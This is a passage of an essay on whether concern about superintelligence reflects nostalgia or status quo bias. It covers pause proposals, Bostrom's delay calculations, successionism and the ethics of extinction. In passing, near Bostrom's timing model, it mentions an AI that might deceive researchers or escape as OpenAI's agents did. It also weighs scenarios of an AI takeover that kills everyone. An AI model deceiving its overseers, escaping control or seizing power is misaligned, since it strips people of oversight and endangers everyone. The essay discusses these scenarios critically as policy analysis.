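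Byron was right about the hardship. Economic historians call the decades before the 1840s Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed in Manchester that profits were rising while workers stayed poor. Robert Allen, who coined the term, estimated that output per worker in Britain grew by about 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only about 12 per cent. He argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, so most of the gains went to its owners. Wages caught up only after the owners had reinvested enough of those profits to equip the whole economy, by which time a cropper who was 30 in 1812 would have been nearly 60.

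The Luddites therefore had good reason to complain, but their complaint differs from the concern about superintelligence because extinction would benefit no one. The Luddites lost their livelihoods while most people got cheaper cloth. Transformer predicts that resistance to AI over jobs will fail as the Luddites' did, because most people will welcome lower legal fees.

### The objection as a diagnosis

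Critics who call the concern romantic offer a diagnosis of the people who hold it:

1. People who worry about superintelligence are nostalgic for an older world or hostile to new knowledge.
2. They worry because of this attitude and not because of evidence.
3. Their worry therefore gives nobody else a reason to worry.

If people worry about superintelligence because they are hostile to technology in general, their worry is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. Concluding from this that superintelligence is safe would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. This explanation of their worry can be tested, because people with that hostility should oppose many other technologies too.

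Bill Joy was an early target of this objection. In April 2000 he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. An atomic bomb had required rare materials and a government, but he feared a single person might be able to misuse the new technologies. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Some critics called him a neo-Luddite, although he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had made the charge easier to make by quoting Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who murdered three people in a campaign against industrial society. He condemned the murders but thought the passage he quoted deserved an answer.

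Other critics had better arguments. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell millions of cancer patients that scientists were abandoning new treatments because someone might misuse the methods behind them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid complained that Joy had ignored how society shapes the use of inventions. The law professor John McGinnis thought governments could not enforce a ban on advanced AI because research is easy to hide, and he preferred to speed up work on safe AI. These objections would be no stronger or weaker if Joy had been nostalgic.

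Marc Andreessen applied the diagnosis much more widely in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He opens it with "We are being lied to" and complains that Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator haunt people's nightmares (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*). He claims that society has suffered a 60-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life (404 Media, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*). He lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "de-growth" among the campaign's names.

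People who use these terms often disagree with each other, and many who worry about existential risk want more economic growth, so the list doesn't show that they share a motive. Andreessen's charge of murder is a more serious argument, because it concerns consequences. He argues that if AI would have saved people's lives, anyone who prevented it from existing is responsible for their deaths. By the same reasoning, anyone who built a lethal system too early would be responsible for the deaths it caused. Choosing between delaying AI and risking building it too early therefore requires estimating how many people each would kill.

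### Yudkowsky and Lovecraft

The 2026 essay from Human Progress gives the most literary version of the diagnosis. It begins with a cartoon popular in the AI industry that shows a language model as a Shoggoth (a monster invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft) wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask represents the training that makes a model polite, and the monster represents whatever is underneath.

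In Lovecraft's stories, scientists discover truths they would have been happier not knowing. The narrator of *The Call of Cthulhu* (1928) says that "We live on a placid island of ignorance", and expects that people will one day either go mad from what they learn or flee into a new dark age. Human Progress accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky of wanting people to flee, since he would outlaw much AI research and bomb rogue data centres. It also quotes a 1933 essay in which Lovecraft claimed that machines had permanently destroyed the need for full employment, and says that American senators who want to protect jobs from AI share this fear.

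A resemblance like this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Flood warnings resemble the story of Noah, but forecasters don't base them on it. The two fears also differ, because Lovecraft's characters suffer from learning too much, while Yudkowsky fears that people will build a superintelligence before they have learned enough. Human Progress still has a point. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the ban Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want would cover research into better AI algorithms. That would limit what people are allowed to find out, even if the motive is unrelated to Lovecraft's fear.

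The essay's best argument, which doesn't depend on Lovecraft, is that the dangers of AI are the dangers of intelligence in general, so anyone who is optimistic about human intelligence should be optimistic about AI too. It quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who called it "racist" to think AI systems more dangerous than humans, though it takes him to be partly joking. This is a direct objection to the concern, but its weakness is that human intelligence is fairly safe partly because no human is much cleverer than everyone else together. Dictators need helpers and eventually die, while a superintelligence might do neither. The essay grants that mass death and destruction from AI are "real possibilities".

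### Whether the diagnosis fits

The argument for concern does not assume that the past was better or that machines are unnatural. Someone who thinks the modern world is wonderful could accept all its premises, and would have more to lose if they were true.

Many of the people who hold the concern are not hostile to technology. On their book's website, under the heading *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and new drugs, and less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst forecasts of climate change. They think that humanity could build superintelligence safely if it took much longer. One of their proposals is stronger evidence than their professed enthusiasm. Bostrom reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses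 to help humanity through the transition, which no Romantic would propose.

Bostrom himself helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want people to use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also wants to slow it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, yet even he said after the attack on Hugging Face, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

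These examples show that hostility to technology can't be the general explanation for the concern. The concern could still be mistaken, because people who love technology can be wrong about it, and some of them have a financial interest in selling it.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks both sides treat "technology" as if it were one thing. She calls this a bucket error, Anna Salamon's term for treating separate ideas as one. In Salamon's example, a girl who hopes to be a writer runs away in tears when someone tells her she has misspelled a word, because she thinks writers must spell well. Elmore points out that a hair clip, a plough, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology. Knowing that an invention is technology is therefore very little help in judging whether it will do good, and treaties against chemical weapons have not held civilisation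 back.

One reader answered that "technology is good" can be a sensible rule of thumb if people drop it when they have strong evidence against it. The rule against lying works the same way, reminding people that they need a good reason to break it. This defence is fair, but it already allows for exceptions. The same reader rightly saw no contradiction in thinking that AI would probably turn out to be the best technology ever and that its existential risk was far too high.

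### Allies who do reject technology

Critics are right that some opponents of AI reject much of modern life. The neo-Luddite writers John Zerzan and Chellis Glendinning oppose modern technology as a threat to freedom and blame it for cancer. Others have narrower aims that still extend well beyond superintelligence. Human Progress mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction of new AI data centres until there are national safeguards. It also mentions Senator Josh Hawley's wish to ban self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs.

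A neo-Luddite would oppose superintelligence whether or not it was dangerous, so his opposition is no evidence of danger. His support for a ban could still affect how long it lasts. Someone who wants to wait for better safety research will want to lift the ban when the research succeeds, but an ally who never wanted the technology will look for reasons to keep the ban. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Campaigners who want a temporary ban therefore have good reason to write the conditions for ending it into the law from the start.

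### What the proposals would stop

Whether the concern would set technology back depends on the policy it leads to. In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call went further, seeking a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the 2025 call had over 50,000 signatures.

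The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less. It calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, in case it becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi) reproduces a count showing that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Soares accused the letter of "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

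Amodei's September essay asks for a slowdown now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his steps: outside evaluators at each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models, but Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities.

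Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China to slow down for many years. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's decision to compete.

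| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Call for a ban, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period stated |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The speed of progress at leading companies | Perhaps a year or two |
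| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research, by a pause and then a treaty | Many years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, the computers it needs and research into better algorithms | No fixed end |

All of these proposals would leave vaccines, reactors and rockets alone, and most would let people keep using the AI models they already have, so they are not proposals against technology in general. But they could still affect work they don't target. The same model may design drugs, write software and help to build its successor, so limiting its abilities would also slow drug design. Controls on computers could also affect scientists who use them to model the climate.

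A pause could fail in other ways. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries, or into the armed forces if the law exempts national security. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during a pause, so that AI would advance very suddenly once it ended. He thinks a pause would do the least harm if a leading company used some of its lead to work on safety, since the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. However, that lead may be only a few months.

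### What earlier restraint cost

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire genes that cause cancer. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the halt with precautions based on each experiment's risk. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

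The rules did hinder some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. A rival team avoided the rules by making the gene chemically, and American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982. The delay was short partly because the scientists who asked for the halt were eager to do the research themselves.

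Human cloning shows that restraint can last. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born. The ban was easy to keep because few people wanted a clone and the risks to a child were obvious, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Some countries also banned the cloning of embryos for research, which hindered medical research. Companies have far stronger reasons to build superintelligence than anyone had to clone a person.

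Nuclear power is the best example for people who fear restraint. Andreessen's manifesto, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". His history is doubtful. Scholars usually trace the principle to German environmental policy of the early 1970s, and high costs and weak demand also stopped many American reactors. But he is right that the restraint did harm. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

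The halt on DNA experiments covered a narrow set of experiments, and a conference could end it. No comparable body could end the opposition to nuclear power by declaring it safe enough. A law on superintelligence could follow either pattern. The 2025 call has features of both, because it includes conditions for lifting the ban but does not specify who decides when they have been met.

### What a year's delay costs

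We can assess Andreessen's charge of murder by counting lives. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is about 0.75 per cent of the 8.3 billion people alive. If a safe superintelligence would immediately end all deaths, and only people now alive count, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 83 million lives on average, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

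The exact condition is slightly easier to meet, because some of the people whom a delay kills would have died in the extinction anyway. If d is the share of people who die in a year, a₀ the risk of extinction if developers launch now and a₁ the risk if they wait a year, waiting saves lives when

(1 − d) × (1 − a₁) > 1 − a₀.

For a delay to be worthwhile, a year's work would have to reduce a current risk of 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. It would have to remove about a seventh of a 5 per cent risk, or about three quarters of a 1 per cent risk. If the risk is as low as Yann LeCun thinks, no delay could be worthwhile on these assumptions.

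The assumptions favour speed, and the price of delay changes a great deal when they do.

| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 percentage points |
| It prevents only half of deaths | 0.37 |
| It gives people ten extra years of life, and we count years instead of lives | 0.15 |
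| It ends all deaths, and ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 |
| The same, with a hundred future people for each | 0.007 |

In the row about extra years, 62 million people lose ten years each if there is a year's delay, a total of 620 million years of life. In an extinction, each of the 8.3 billion people now alive would lose about 50 years, the 40 they can expect on average plus the ten they would have gained. That comes to 415 billion years, so the loss from a year's delay is about 0.15 per cent of the loss from extinction.

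If future people count, a smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify a short delay, because extinction would prevent them from being born and the delay wouldn't. How many of them to count, and whether humanity's survival has value of its own, are ethical questions that can't be settled with death statistics. But a delay also exposes people to other dangers for longer. If superintelligence would halve a 10 per cent risk per century from those dangers, the reduction needed rises by about 0.05 percentage points for each year of delay.

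If superintelligence took ten years to defeat disease, launching it a year later would make every cure arrive a year later, so a long wait for the cures supports delay less than it may seem to. The loss would shrink more if weaker AI systems, which most of the proposals would allow, could discover many of the same cures. If the delay achieved nothing, because other developers carried on or researchers wasted the time, the loss would bring no benefit in return.

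### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom thinks that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of death were as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a is the risk that everyone dies at once, launching gives people a longer life on average when

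(1 − a) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, as Bostrom assumes in some of his models, the limit falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. One critic objected that the argument would justify killing 97 per cent of people to lengthen the lives of the rest. The reply was that the calculation shows only when average life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although on average they would lose nothing.

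His other models allow for waiting. If p is the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate now and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which gives the following delays.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% of its value a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
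|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, the work is finished without a long delay.

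The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay, though. It uses a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, which is more than three times the 0.75 per cent that Bostrom's own count of deaths implies. He gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years that people have left on average, but most people now alive are young and will die much later. At 0.75 per cent, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to what Lifland wants than to what Amodei wants.

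The average also doesn't show how people's interests conflict. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not live to see a superintelligence that arrives in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old can easily wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the old, sick and poor would favour an earlier launch. Some of them may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects young people's concern for their parents to roughly cancel this out.

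In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than that suggests. He says that his models don't support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that appears to be his says that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He notes that when future generations do count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs the risk of launching AGI against other threats to humanity instead of ordinary deaths. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble.

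Bostrom advises moving quickly until a superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. This assumes that they could study it safely, which is doubtful if it might deceive them or escape as OpenAI's agents did. It also assumes that someone could make every leading developer stop at the right moment. The July letter asks governments to develop the tools for doing that.

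## Whether preferring a human future is a bias

Any estimate of what a delay is worth takes for granted that human extinction would be a great loss. Some critics deny this, or deny it as long as AI carries on in humanity's place. Their objection goes deeper than the charge of nostalgia because it would apply even if every warning about a takeover were correct:

1. Humanity is valuable for its intelligence, its creativity and its capacity for a good life, and its biology is incidental.
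2. AI could have as much of these as people have, or more.
3. If AI replaced humanity, nothing of value would therefore be lost.
4. Anyone who would still mind is just attached to what is familiar.

This is the replacement view. People who hold it are sometimes known as successionists, because they think of AI as humanity's rightful successor.

### Moravec, Sutton, Fuller and Deutsch

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first to defend the view at length. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that robots could replace people in every essential task from about 2050. The machines would spread through the universe and leave the Earth as a nature reserve for "meek humans". He wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy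 successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

In a 1995 statement recorded by Elon University, Moravec claimed that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But children don't normally bring about their parents' deaths. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt pressed him on what would happen if companies run by robots broke the rules. Moravec admitted that the arrangement was unstable, and that a bankrupt company might leave machines unsupervised in space. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

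Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argues that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed us. He gave Dwarkesh Patel four steps for this argument in the interview *Richard Sutton*: no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

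Many people who worry about superintelligence would accept all four steps, as Patel did, but Sutton disagrees with them about whether to mind the outcome. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. He warns against "the feeling of entitlement", the idea that we were here first and should always have things our way. The world seems "pretty bad" to him now, so he is open to change. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what would replace him.

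Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, which is a large concession, since a takeover would be imposed on nearly everyone. Even if succession is inevitable, as he claims, that doesn't make it good, just as murder is wrong even though everyone eventually dies.

According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton gave other reasons for his view in a 2023 talk. He called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might deserve to be treated more like citizens. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

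The sociologist Steve Fuller makes a different objection in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: "Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity". Fuller thinks a disaster that killed many people, but not everyone, is much more likely than extinction, and that severe disruption lets societies pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block. He also thinks that being human doesn't require the body of *Homo sapiens*, and that a human mind might be better off outside one.

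According to Fuller, people who live through a great change usually adjust their values until they approve of it. He concedes that those who did not survive might disagree, which weakens his argument considerably, because asking only the survivors leaves out the people with the best reason to object. And if survivors approve because they have adapted, their approval is poor evidence that the change was good.

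David Deutsch comes close to the replacement view without stating it. His remark that it is "racist" to fear AIs more than humans was about the danger AIs pose. Human Progress compares such fear to prejudice against foreign peoples. Someone who fears a system because of how it has behaved in tests isn't prejudiced in this way. But Deutsch's accusation fits a person who would refuse to care about a conscious AI merely because it was made of silicon.

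It is unclear how many people hold the replacement view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, describes the view as a niche position with influential supporters, including Google's co-founder Larry Page. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a gathering of successionists attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their attendance doesn't prove that they agreed, since the article's reporter was also there.

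Critics of successionism can make the same charge of bias against it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why the idea spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. One plausible reason is that it comforts people who are building something they think might replace us. As with nostalgia, though, such a motive wouldn't show that the view is false.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias means preferring an existing state because it exists rather than for its merits. In one study, two groups of Californians chose among six combinations of price and reliability for their electricity. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

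Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe this study and propose a way to detect the bias. Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Some people expect it to do more harm than good, because people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. The test has four steps:

1. Take the change that someone opposes, in this case an increase in intelligence.
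2. Ask about the opposite change, such as a safe way of making everyone slightly less intelligent.
3. If that would be bad too, the person must think the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Ask why. If there is no good answer, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

The test works because few levels are local optima. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had produced the level of intelligence that makes people's lives go best.

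Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the status quo. If someone proposed making everybody four inches taller, we could reasonably reply that clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so the change would cost a lot and achieve little. Other possible reasons are that evolution has already found the best level, that the change is too risky, or that we owe nothing to the new kinds of people it would create. Bostrom and Ord think none of these reasons justifies opposing higher intelligence.

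Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offer a permanent treatment that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord ask why the higher level of intelligence would be acceptable then but not in the first place.

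The test concerns only good and bad consequences, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether a change might violate someone's rights. They also acknowledge that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since it is easier to believe that the best level lies in a wide range than in a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose, and that they missed one way of answering it.

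### Three ways humanity might end

Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone to take the resources they use. To apply the reversal test, consider the number of people killed each year. Nearly everyone thinks that raising this number would be bad and lowering it would be good, so they aren't treating the present number as ideal, and the charge of status quo bias fails. People want to live even when that requires changing the status quo, as when a drowning man wants to be rescued.

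The killing would also be wrong in a way the test doesn't measure, because the victims would lose years of life they wanted and nobody would have asked them. We don't excuse human murderers for being very intelligent, so refusing to excuse an AI on those grounds isn't prejudice.

In the second case, people choose to change gradually into something else. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner party told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their minds instead. Someone who finds this repellent could ask whether the opposite change, giving up glasses, pacemakers or written language, would make people better off. If not, why would the present mixture of body and machine be exactly right?

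Bostrom and Ord's poison could also come and go many times, with a new treatment each time, until people were far more intelligent than anyone is today. It is hard to say which treatment they should have refused. As a schoolboy, Moravec made a similar argument by asking when a person would stop being human if their brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job.

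The charge of bias has force against someone who objects only that the result wouldn't be human, because they haven't explained why our present form is the best one. A better objection is that uploading would kill people who thought they were becoming immortal if the copies of their minds behaved like the originals but felt nothing. Another is that the change might be less voluntary than it looked, for instance if nobody could get a job without an implant. Someone with no attachment to the status quo could share these objections, because they concern particular risks and pressures.

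In the third case, people freely have fewer and fewer children. The last human dies in old age about 120 years later, well cared for, and AI carries on. Under the reversal test, someone who thinks that both a fall and a rise in today's population would be bad has to explain why. The test is inconclusive here because a fall to zero is a very large change, and the best population size is quite plausibly above zero.

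Another way to look for bias is to reverse the replacement. Imagine a planet where conscious, contented AIs have lived for a million years and are about to die out peacefully and leave the planet to human beings. Someone who would regret their disappearance as much as ours favours whatever already exists, while someone who would regret only ours favours human beings. Philosophers have defended both attitudes, though either may look like bias.

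### Three defences of attachment

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism in an essay published in 2011. He argued that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. A museum shouldn't destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Someone who loves the painting wants that particular painting to survive, not just an equal amount of beauty. If Cohen is right, some preference for what exists is reasonable, so it isn't status quo bias in Bostrom and Ord's sense, which covers only inappropriate preferences.

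One objection to Cohen's principle is that it would have given our predecessors a reason to stay as they were. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, without being able to foresee music, science or novels. Cohen could answer that a large enough gain outweighs the reason to conserve. But successionists often claim that AI would be vastly better than humanity, so his principle may justify keeping humanity only if its successor would be slightly better.

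Bernard Williams's 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice" defends loyalty to human beings in particular. Sutton asks people to step back from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". Williams thought there was no such point of view. He held that things matter only if they matter to someone, and that for us a creature's being human is already a reason to care about it. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the question to ask anyone who agreed with them would be which side they were on.

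Peter Singer objected that people have often used that question to stir up loyalty in wars and ethnic conflicts and to treat doubt as treason. Williams thought the comparison with racism failed because racists usually felt they had to invent some further fact, such as lower intelligence, whereas people who say "he's a human being" feel no such need. Even if this is how people reason, it doesn't show that they are right to reason that way. If AIs were conscious, they could use the same argument to favour each other over us.

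The post *Alignment and succession* similarly argues that people are "allowed to have goals just because" they have them, even if someone has proved that a different future would be better. One reader called this self-defeating and asked what would follow if the post had "proved" that a future with people in power was better. The reader has a point, since successionists could ignore that proof by the same rule. But the post could still be right that people don't need a proof before they defend their own lives.

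Samuel Scheffler's defence starts from how people live now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also imagines that everyone has become infertile. Neither event would shorten the reader's own life, but Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart and stop caring about their work, especially long projects such as curing cancer. If so, much of what people value depends on others coming after them. He later argued that valuing something usually includes wanting it to last, and that friendships, jokes and songs would disappear with humanity.

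This explains well why people would regret an empty world. It is less clear that those who come after us have to be human. A composer or physicist might reasonably feel that her work had a future if conscious AIs continued to play her music or improve her theory. Cancer research would no longer matter to anyone, but researchers would have little reason to regret that, since there would be no more cancer.

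### Everyone's death and humanity's absence

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the question of whether the process of going extinct would be bad from the question of whether it would be bad for humanity to be gone afterwards. In 2025 Torres applied this distinction to extinction caused by a superintelligence, while doubting that it is likely. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an extinction would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will. They disagree about whether anything else about it would be bad.

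On what Torres calls equivalence views, an extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it causes. If a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, these views imply that there would be nothing to regret. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications, and still considers a violent extinction unimaginably terrible. Its victims might also suffer more than those of other disasters, because they couldn't take comfort in the thought that life would go on for others.

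Further-loss views also count what would be missing after extinction as bad. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants. Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might live over the next ten million years, about 60,000 times as many as are alive now. For someone who counts every happy life that could have existed, losing those lives is much worse than the deaths.

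Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. David Benatar, for example, thinks coming into existence is always a harm. He would still condemn a superintelligence that killed people, because he accepts only an extinction in which people choose to have no children. A few radical environmentalists have called for killing everyone, but most pro-extinctionists reject killing.

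The table shows how these positions would judge the main cases. The last column considers an AI successor, which complicates all of them.

| Position | AI kills everyone | Humanity dies out by choice, leaving nobody | Humanity dies out by choice, and AI carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Very bad | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss of future happy lives | Very bad | Very bad | Perhaps good, if the AIs are conscious and happy |
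| Further loss of human relationships and culture | Very bad | Bad | Bad, except for whatever the AIs keep going |
| Benatar's pro-extinctionism | Very bad | Better than continuing | Worse than leaving nobody, if the AIs are conscious |

Someone who cares mainly about the number of happy lives therefore has less reason to insist on a human future than someone who cares about human relationships. Both may say they want to prevent extinction and still want quite different futures, because "human extinction" can be defined in different ways. Bostrom, for example, has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include a superintelligence. On that definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

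### What remains if replacement is acceptable

Suppose the critics are right that a good successor could fully make up for humanity's absence. Let D be the badness of killing everyone alive, F the value of the future people would otherwise have had, and S the value of the successor's future. A violent takeover then costs

D + F − S.

If the successor's future is exactly as valuable as ours would have been, F and S cancel out, but D, the violent death of 8.3 billion people, remains. Objecting to those deaths doesn't require thinking that humans are better than machines or that our species should last forever.

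A strict maximiser could reply that if S is large enough, the total is negative and the takeover is worthwhile. But the same successor could do even more good without killing anyone, so the maximiser would have to show that there was no peaceful way to create it, or that the loss from waiting for one would be greater than D. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will reject the calculation. Sutton's own condition that change should be voluntary also rules out a violent takeover.

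The critics also assume that a future controlled by a superintelligence would have great value. A system could be clever enough to take over the world but have no experiences, in which case its future might be worth nothing. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence uses the whole planet to make paper clips. Its success would not make the paper clips valuable. The orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, applies to systems that replace humans as well as to those that serve them.

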